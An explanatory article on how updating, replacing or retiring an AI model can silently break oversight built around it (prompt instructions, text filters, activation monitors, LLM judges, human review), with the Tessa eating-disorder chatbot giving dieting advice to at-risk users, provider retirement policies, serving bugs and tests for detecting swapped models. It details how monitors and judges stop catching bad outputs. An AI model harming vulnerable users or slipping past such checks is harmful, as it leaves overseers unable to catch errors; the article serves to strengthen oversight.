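# How updating or replacing an AI model can silently break the oversight built around it

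## What an oversight procedure assumes about the model beneath it

Organisations that use AI systems usually put checks around them. They write instructions into the system's prompt, filter its text, attach monitors, have other AI models grade the answers, and ask people to read a sample. An oversight procedure is any such step, carried out by software or people, that is meant to prevent, detect or correct bad outputs and actions. Most organisations tune and test their checks on one version of the underlying model, which is the trained AI model that the application calls to produce its outputs. When a company later updates that model, with or without renaming it, or someone replaces it with a different one, the checks can keep running but no longer catch what people built them to catch.

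### The Tessa chatbot

An early case involved Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it on its website from February 2022. University researchers wrote the content, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the software. Tessa answered from a decision tree of prewritten replies, so the researchers could read every reply it was able to send.

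*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes six months of monthly transcript reviews for the chatbot Tessa, covering more than 150,000 messages. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, Tessa's stock reply congratulated the user on their hard work. The team rewrote replies like that one, and found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments from March 10, 2020 onward. In a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), 700 women at high risk either used the chatbot or went on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group (a standardised difference of 0.19), and the chatbot group's odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about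 twice as high.

Later in 2022, Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, as its chief executive Michiel Rauws confirmed in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Tessa could now generate answers that nobody had written, and neither the transcript reviews nor the trial covered any of those answers.

The trouble surfaced around Memorial Day weekend in 2023. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), the replies soon included a target of losing 1 to 2 pounds a week and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss* reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa she had an eating disorder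 and still got advice to cut calories. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30.

Cass knew about the change, but whether NEDA knew is disputed. Rauws told Michigan Public that the new feature was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved. Thompson's remarks in the first days fit that account. She described Tessa to VentureBeat as a "closed product", then spent days waiting for Cass to explain how the advice had got into it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who had helped lead the research, told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023) that she did not know where it came from either. Cass was slow to clear this up. When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked whether the company had added AI to Tessa (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating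 Disorders*, 2023), Rauws answered that some of its chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them.

Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an off-guideline answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023; Thompson said she did not know which instance he meant. Even if Rauws is right, someone can report a bad answer without realising that a generative model wrote it. Most likely, the vendor knew that Tessa could now compose its own replies, but neither the organisation responsible for it nor the scientists who had tested it understood this. The contract may have allowed for the change in some form.

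*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) points out that Tessa was never purely rule-based. Even before the upgrade, it used an algorithm to sort users' messages into positive, negative and unsure. But that algorithm only chose among replies that people had written, so the reviewers' work still applied to it. After the upgrade, Tessa was no longer limited to those replies. A month before NEDA launched Tessa, Chan and colleagues had warned that any change might introduce new faults, so they wanted transcript review to continue even on a "finalized" program. They had seen this happen in January 2020, when they added a system-wide reminder message and some users then found that they could no longer opt out of messages.

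### Providers, deployers and model names

A model change involves two roles. The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model, and the deployer is the organisation that builds it into a product or process and answers for its use. The deployer therefore takes the blame for problems caused by a change the provider made. Cass was roughly the provider and NEDA the deployer, although Cass also did much of the building.

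A deployer typically accesses a model over the internet by name, which can be either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated, supposedly fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives an example of each: `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. An undated name is not always an alias, since Anthropic's models from the 4.6 generation on have fixed names without dates.

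The model behind an alias can change quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries for the alias `chat-latest` between May 5 and August 6, 2026. In June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August it pointed to the latest model for paying Plus and Pro users, so the rule for choosing the model had changed too. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Providers offer snapshots partly because a new model that is better overall can be worse at particular tasks. OpenAI admitted that this can happen in a 2023 post, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

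A snapshot is more stable than an alias, though parts of the system can still change. Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) fixed under a given name, but may change the software around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each next word. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

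### Five checks on one assistant

Suppose a city welfare office (the deployer) runs an online assistant that answers residents' questions about housing support and disability payments. A hosting company (the provider) serves an openly downloadable model under an alias. It also gives the office access to the model's internal numerical states, which providers of closed models generally don't share. Examples of bad outputs would be telling an eligible tenant that she does not qualify, or advising someone to leave income off a form.

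In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to advise business owners. It was built on Microsoft's AI service and meant to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. The City (2024) reported that the chatbot failed to answer basic questions and that its page told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice.

The welfare office uses five checks, and each rests on a different assumption about the model.

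**Instructions in the prompt.** The office's standing instructions forbid the model to rule on anyone's entitlement and require it to refer such questions to a caseworker. This assumes that the same words will keep producing the same behaviour. OpenAI's API reference warns that identical messages could work differently on two snapshots of GPT-4o released three months apart, and it classes such differences as backwards-compatible. Software built on the model still runs after such a change, so the office's system has no error to report.

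A text filter blocks replies that contain phrases such as "you do not qualify", or strings of digits that look like a resident's identity number. It works only if bad outputs keep the wording and form it covers. If a new model tells an eligible tenant "this scheme is probably meant for other households", the tenant is just as misinformed, but the filter lets the reply through. Word matching also makes mistakes when the model hasn't changed. The crisis module of Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot, once responded to the phrase "hurting myself" by asking about suicide, when the user had been describing how to avoid negative talk about her body. Many filters are trained classifiers, which handle paraphrase better but may still miss outputs unlike the examples they learned from. A filter may also be called through an alias, a name that can be redirected to a newer version of the filter. For example,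 the moderation model that OpenAI lists for scoring inputs and outputs is named `omni-moderation-latest`.

**Activation monitors.** While a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads those numbers to flag a risk. In the simplest version it takes the activations h, computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

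and raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold t. The office's contractor fitted w, b and t on recorded conversations, so that the score runs high when the model gives an answer that the city's rules do not support. The assumption is that the model represents this risk in the same direction of its activation space, and at about the same scale, as when the contractor did the fitting. Further training can change h. If the new list has a different length, the multiplication fails and someone finds out. If the length is the same, the formula still returns a number, and the number may mean very little.

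**Judges.** A judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The office's judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, and anything below 3 goes to staff. The office picked that cut-off after comparing the judge's scores with caseworkers' verdicts on several hundred answers, so the office is assuming that a 3 still indicates the same accuracy as it did then. A new underlying model can make this assumption false by writing answers unlike those in the comparison, perhaps longer and more confident ones. An update to the judge's own model can also make it false, even if the assistant doesn't change.

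Caseworkers review every flagged conversation and one in fifty of the rest. They have learned that the model mixes up two similar housing schemes, so they read carefully when either one comes up and skim routine questions about opening hours. They assume that the model's mistakes will keep occurring on the same topics and will look the same as before.

The five are not fully independent. The caseworkers mostly read cases that the filter, the monitor or the judge flagged. If the monitor's scores stop varying, the caseworkers' queue gets shorter, which looks like an improvement.

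### What counts as a silent failure

Let p be the share of the assistant's outputs that would be bad without a given check, and c the share of those that the check prevents or catches. The share of outputs that are bad and get through is then

$$p\,(1 - c)$$

A model change silently breaks a check when c was acceptable on the old model but is too low on the new one for the same kinds of input, and the check keeps running with no error message or alarm.

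The definition depends on c, the judge's catch rate, because a better model can hide a drop in it. Say the old model gives 20 bad answers per thousand and the judge catches 90% of them, so 2 get through. The new model gives only 10, but the judge catches 60%, so 4 get through and harm doubles even though the model improved. If the new model gave only 2 bad answers per thousand, fewer than 1 would get through and residents would be better off. The judge would still have failed silently, because the office would be relying on a 90% catch rate when the actual rate was 60%.

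An outage is different because people notice it. WIRED found that Tessa had begun sending users a maintenance message, which nobody could mistake for a working service. If the welfare office's judge stops returning scores, the software can hold back answers until someone repairs the judge.

The term also excludes checks that never worked. New York's plan to ground its chatbot in official web pages may have been inadequate from the start, and nothing in The City's account ties the errors to a model change. One of Tessa's errors may also fall outside the term. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots in which the chatbot urged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. Rauws told Michigan Public that this text was pre-scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, the advice was a fault in the scripts, unrelated to the generative upgrade.

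The effects of a change in users are harder to separate from those of a change in the model. An unchanged model can start producing more bad outputs because different people ask it different questions, and Thompson first explained Tessa's behaviour this way. She told VentureBeat that traffic had jumped by 600% and that "bad actors" were trying to trick the chatbot. The users had changed, since news about the closure of NEDA's telephone helpline drew in people who wanted to test Tessa with questions about weight loss. Cass counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 from that weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal. But a program limited to prewritten replies cannot compose a calorie-deficit plan, so the new users exposed a fault that the upgrade had created. How often Tessa gave such advice before they came is unknown. Thompson said that some 5,200 earlier users had made no complaints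 to NEDA, but that is hard to reconcile with the October screenshots, and people at risk of an eating disorder may not recognise diet tips as something to complain about.

The welfare office could separate the two causes by running the same saved set of residents' questions through the old model and the new one, with the check switched on both times. A fall in c could not then come from a change in what users ask. But this comparison requires a working copy of the old model, and providers retire models on their own schedule. OpenAI gives notice before a shutdown so that customers can test the replacement. An office that doesn't run the comparison before the shutdown has only the old model's saved outputs to compare against.

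## How models are updated, replaced and withdrawn

To compare an old model with its replacement, a deployer has to know that a replacement is coming. Some providers have given a year's warning. Other changes come with no announcement, and a few have surprised the provider too. The main kinds differ in what the deployer can see:

| Change | What happens | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Announced retirement | The provider stops serving a model | A notice with a date, then either errors or answers from a successor |
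| Moved alias | A name starts pointing to a newer version | A changelog entry, if someone reads it |
| Update in place | The provider changes the software around a model and keeps the name | Sometimes a changelog entry |
| Serving fault | A bug makes answers worse | Usually nothing until users complain |
| Routing | Requests for one model go to another | A notice, or nothing |
| Quantization | The host stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory and money | Usually nothing |
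| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on new examples | Everything if the deployer does it, perhaps nothing if the host does |
| Change of vendor | The deployer moves to another company's model | Everything, because the deployer decides it |

### Retirement and notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants such as its coding models. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can also retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Actual notice is sometimes shorter than promised. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be generally available models, would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its deprecation page gives no reason. By the end of October, a user of OpenAI's community forum had complained of a shutdown "without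 required notice".

Anthropic promises less notice. Its *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, whereas an earlier version gave at least six months. But Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. The snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` stopped working on November 30, 2026, 61 days after the notice, and the undated name `claude-sonnet-4-5` stopped with it. Amazon and Google set their own schedules, so a deployer that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service has to look up different dates.

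Anthropic's API returns an error when a request names a retired model, whereas Google often redirects such requests to another model. According to Google's changelog for its Gemini API, the company deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash` on October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing it, and now answers requests for it with `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google also redirected requests for an older model, `gemini-2.5-pro`, although it had written on September 18 that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, reports that Google deprecated `gemini-2.5-pro` on November 2 and from December 1 sent those requests to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a model from its lighter Flash line.

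Some applications will detect that switch because the new model no longer accepts certain settings. Others have no way to detect a switch. Google will route `gemini-4-argon` to `gemini-4-carbon` from December 15, and it tells customers that both models accept the same requests, so existing software will keep working. The deployer's checks will also keep running, though the deployer may never have tested them on the new model.

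On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. Microsoft lets deployers choose whether a deployment switches automatically to another version when its model retires or starts returning errors. An error interrupts the service, but it is probably better for oversight because somebody then has to pick a replacement and has a reason to test it.

### What developers do when a model retires

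*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) looked at how developers respond to model retirements. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved changes to a project, each with a short message) that named a retired model alongside words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Kim then compared them with the official retirement dates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which left 5,139 commits that appeared to move away from a retiring model, 3,933 of them from models that had already shut down.

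Keyword matching is crude, so two graduate researchers each read the same 300 commits without seeing the other's labels. They agreed closely on five of their six questions (a kappa of 0.89 to 0.95, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Only 62% of the commits were actual migrations. Many of the rest updated a list of available models or just mentioned a model. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim reweighted the results. This raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval of 79 to 84). The median migration came 39 days after shutdown.

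Kim's abstract overstates the data when it describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. The two readers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs of something broken in production. Another 45% were planned changes with no breakage mentioned in their messages, and 14% were tidying of model lists. Kim points out that some shutdowns were soft, some applications were not in active use, and some developers don't write down the symptom. Multiplying 82% by 40% gives a rough estimate that about a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs, which is high given that the shutdown dates were published.

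Longer notice seems to help. An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, against 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. In Kim's regression, which leaves Google out, each doubling of the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60 to 65%. The size of this effect is doubtful, though. OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, had by far the lowest late share, at 13%. But it was a whole interface whose users had to rewrite code, which may have pushed them to plan. Four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice had late shares ranging from 59% to 97%. Across the 13 retirements that Kim could compare, the correlation between notice and lateness was -0.53 (p = 0.06).

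A firm shutdown date also leads developers to rush out fixes. In the week after each of three short-notice Claude shutdowns, developers committed 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week. Fixes did not spike this way for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown date moved by two months.

Most of the changes were small. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it instead of keeping it in a settings file. In about a quarter of migrations, the name appeared in three or more files. A few projects already sent their calls through a layer designed to make models interchangeable. Their fixes were smaller than those of projects adding such a layer, but 70% of those fixes were still late. Experience didn't seem to help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late migrations was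 73% both the first time and later on.

Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite (a fixed set of test cases that developers run on both versions to find what got worse). This undercounts testing, since a team can test a model without mentioning it in a commit. But Kim also examined the changes themselves and found that 11% added a line that checks or evaluates something and 8% modified a prompt. The typical developer seems to have changed only the model name.

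Silent failures made up 8% of genuine migrations (14 of 180). Requests to a retired model return an error, but error handlers in these applications hid it behind an apologetic chat message, an empty result or a canned answer. One breed-identification app returned "Golden Retriever" to every user. In another project, a developer found that the AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks. An automated judge could fail the same way. If the provider retired the model behind the welfare office's judge and the error handler returned an empty result, software that treated an empty result as "no problem found" would pass every answer.

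Few developers left their provider when a model was retired. Of the migrations with a named destination, 8% were to another provider and 16% added a second provider. Switching providers is likely to disrupt the checks more than moving to the same provider's next version, but the deployer at least knows about the change.

Fine-tuned applications needed the most new code to move, with a median of 693 added lines, compared with 6 for applications that only used prompts. The extra training doesn't carry over to the new model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base model, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. A deployer that trained its guardrails into a model on that platform will need another way to get the same behaviour from the successor.

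### What a dated snapshot guarantees

Providers often change which model an alias points to. OpenAI pointed `chat-latest` to a new model again on October 7 and on November 24, 2026. Google moved `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview model in January 2026 and to a generally available one in May. Some aliases look like the names of particular models. For example, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that OpenAI forwards to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

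A deployer that requests a dated snapshot avoids these moves, but has no guarantee that the snapshot will last beyond the notice period. Snapshots also sometimes cause the outage. In Kim's sample, a pinned snapshot was the immediate cause of 6 of 118 migrations.

A provider can also change the software around a model without changing the model's name, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. This was sensible even though the fix was an improvement, because anyone who had set a monitor's threshold during those three days had set it on a model that made more mistakes, and perhaps different ones.

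Settings can disappear as well. A deployer might have tuned its checks on answers produced at a low "temperature", which makes the choice of words less random. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Requests to that version that include the setting return an error, so deployers can at least see this change.

### Serving faults that the provider missed

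In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the reports first looked like normal variation. Three separate bugs caused the problem, as McAllister (2025) explained in the company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

From August 5, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic across servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so the harm fell heavily on some users. About 30% of those who used the coding tool Claude Code in that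 period had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, and the models occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining bug came from a code change on the same day. Anthropic had tried to improve the step that picks the most probable next words, and the change exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. It affected the model Haiku 3.5 and possibly others.

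Using a dated snapshot gave no protection, because the faults were in the systems that ran the model, not in its weights. Some users suspected Anthropic of lowering quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Anthropic tests changes before a full release, using benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small share of traffic. Its evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and reaches the right answer. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since said it will use more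 sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A deployer would have had an even harder time noticing the problem. If the welfare office handled 10,000 conversations a month and 0.8% of them went to the wrong servers, 80 residents would be affected. Caseworkers reading a random one in fifty conversations would come across one or two of these cases and would have little reason to think the model had changed.

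Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and two related products. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind what it was doing. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which broader tests later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation.

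Customers who used the finished product saw noticeably different behaviour from the same models under the same names, while those who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. The forgetting bug passed human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause despite having full access to the model, the code and its own logs. A deployer therefore seems unlikely to find such a fault by inspection.

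### Testing from outside whether the model has changed

Outsiders can, however, compare outputs statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, collects several answers from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. Call the trusted source P and the service Q. The test estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

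$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are two answers from P to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from Q, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same word fragment or character. If P and Q are the same model, an answer from P resembles an answer from Q about as much as two answers from either one resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a larger distance, the auditor can randomly split all the answers into two groups many times, recompute the distance each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the original.

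With only 25 prompts and about ten short answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power is the probability of catching a real difference. The test was much weaker against the mildest compression, which halves the number of bits per weight. Complete replacements were easier to catch. Even when it compared only characters, the test detected every swap between different models, apart from those within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

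Gao and colleagues' statistical test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on computer code, and the test still found a difference in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. So a provider that fine-tunes a model for one purpose may change its answers on unrelated subjects, including those where a deployer relies on filters and judges. Fine-tuning and quantization can also damage monitors that read the model's internal states.

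Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity service failed, and the answers from one differed from the real Llama model's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes outputs. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

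*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results for the same test. It considers a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. When a quantized version answered 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. For smaller models, power was below 20% even when the quantized version answered every request. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, which included small models and the same kind of compression. The test's power probably depends a good deal on details such as the exact model and settings, so a deployer should measure it before relying on the test.

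Partial substitution matters even if every provider is honest. Anthropic's misrouting never exceeded 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a deployer running this test in August 2025 could easily have missed it, depending largely on how much the misrouted answers differed from the rest.

Simpler methods do worse. Asking a model what it is reveals its developer and model family at best, and Cai and colleagues got correct answers about technical details such as size less than 5% of the time. A classifier they trained to tell original from quantized outputs scored about 50%, no better than chance. Benchmarks barely separate the two. The larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

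Stronger evidence comes from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. These shift with even small changes to the weights. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider has to reveal the log probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely words at each step, but its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return them at all. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that needs no probabilities from the provider, though the auditor must still be able to download the model. The auditor takes one answer from the service and about 100 from a local copy, then checks where the service's words rank among those the copy was likely to produce.

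Researchers have begun to test resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models from ten families to estimate whether a reseller diverts any requests and what share it diverts. The share is the more useful number for the partial changes that Cai and colleagues studied.

Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, but a deployer can detect drift by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The welfare office would have to collect answers when it validates its checks, then repeat the same prompts with the same settings every week or so. If the answers have shifted, the office still doesn't know whether any check has stopped working. The statistical distance between two services predicted the difference in their accuracy on a coding task only moderately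 well (an R² of 0.39). The office therefore has good reason to retest its checks when it detects a shift, but only weak reassurance when it doesn't.

False alarms are less of a problem for the welfare office than for a customer auditing a provider for fraud. Cai and colleagues ran a model locally and found that commercial services never exactly reproduced its output across 100 questions, even with randomness switched off, because hardware and software differ. The customer has to distinguish these differences from the effects of a swapped model. The welfare office mostly doesn't need to, because its filter and judge work on the text they receive, whatever caused it to change.

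Cai and colleagues propose verifying a model's identity by running it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which code and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total throughput by less than 3%. Providers would have to adopt the hardware, and it would prove only that the approved software ran. It would probably not have caught Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, because the bug was in code that the company meant to run.

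## Why a better model can still fail cases the old one handled

A deployer that detects a model change still has to find out what the change did. The new model is usually better on average, but it can get cases wrong that the old model got right. Researchers call each new error a negative flip and each old error that the new model corrects a positive flip.

### Counting negative flips

Suppose the welfare office keeps 1,000 questions from residents, each with a known correct answer. The old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 930. The new model corrects 57 of the old model's 100 mistakes, but it also makes 27 mistakes on questions the old model answered correctly (negative flips). The totals show only the net gain of 30, and they would be the same with any number of negative flips from 0 to 70.

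Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all cases, which here gives 27/1,000, or 2.7%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 27/900, or 3%. Multiplying Sheng and Lu's rate by the old model's accuracy gives Yan and colleagues' rate:

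$$\frac{27}{1000} = \frac{900}{1000} \times \frac{27}{900}$$

The two rates are close when the old model was good and far apart when it was poor.

The 27 new mistakes matter for oversight because the office built its checks around the old model's mistakes. Suppose the checks caught 90 of the old model's 100 mistakes and let 10 through. The new model still makes 43 of those mistakes, and if the checks catch 90% of them, about 4 get through. If the checks catch only a third of the 27 new mistakes, another 18 get through. The total rises from 10 to about 22, even though the new model makes 30 fewer mistakes. The office would have to catch about 79% of the new mistakes to let no more through than before.

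Even in the 43 shared mistakes, the two models may give different wrong answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts such cases too, which the usual flip rate leaves out. They matter because a filter that blocks the wording of the old model's wrong answer may let the new model's through.

A new model can produce negative flips, failing cases the old model handled, even if it is no worse overall. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were new errors and half were fixes, replacing one classifier with the other would break about 5.2% of cases and leave accuracy unchanged. Training lowers the average error, and many sets of weights reach about the same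 average while failing on different images.

Language models behave similarly. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, retrained BERT, an early Google language model, with nothing changed but the random seed. This alone caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of all cases across four tasks. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points on one of those tasks and caused negative flips on 2.8% of cases, about eight times the gain. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to 3 in 10 of a new model's errors were cases the old model had got right. (In the welfare example it is nearly 4 in 10.)

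Some flips are noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put about 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each, with some randomness switched on, and once more with each model always choosing the most probable word. In the single run, 329 questions changed between right and wrong from one model to the other, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over the ten answers. The single run also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions where the chance of a right answer had reliably shifted. So a deployer that tests each question only once will probably investigate some changes that are noise and miss some real ones.

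Cacioli also found that losses can cluster by subject. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, with reliably better results on 306 questions and reliably worse results on 254, but it did worse in law. Llama 3.1 improved in law and did worse in physics. Cacioli's test against shuffled version labels could not rule out chance as the explanation for the number of Qwen losses, though the differences between subjects were statistically significant. A welfare office that chose Qwen 3 for its higher overall score could have got a model that was worse at the legal questions the office cared about.

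### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

An early and much-cited study of a commercial model is Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. GPT-4's results on seven of them were:

| Task | What counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
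| Counting "happy numbers", defined by a digit rule | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Any answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Easy programming problems | Code runs and passes tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |

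On the remaining task, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about 2 points, though it failed some puzzles it had solved in March. GPT-3.5's scores often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4's, such as on the prime-number task, where GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Randomness seems unlikely to explain most of these changes. Chen and colleagues measured it on the opinion survey. Running the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% changed between March and June.

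The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found only a change in how GPT-4 responded, though many people took it as proof that the model had become less capable. They distinguished what a model can do, which it mostly acquires in its initial training, from how it tends to respond, which developers regularly adjust by fine-tuning.

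Their main evidence came from the prime number test. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 prime numbers, and its score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found the reverse. Without doing the arithmetic, the March version had almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

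Chen and colleagues' revised test, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table, mixes 500 primes with 500 composites, so guessing would score about 50%. The March version could have scored about 84% by spotting easy composites from their last digit and otherwise guessing "prime". If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The composites were drawn at random, and about two-thirds of those in the test's range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors, so the same strategy would also fit their result.

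The code result is clearer. The June version of GPT-4 had started to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when run as delivered. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When the revised study removed the extra text and ran the programs again, the March version scored 52% and the June version 70%. The newer version wrote better code, but the added formatting made it less usable as delivered.

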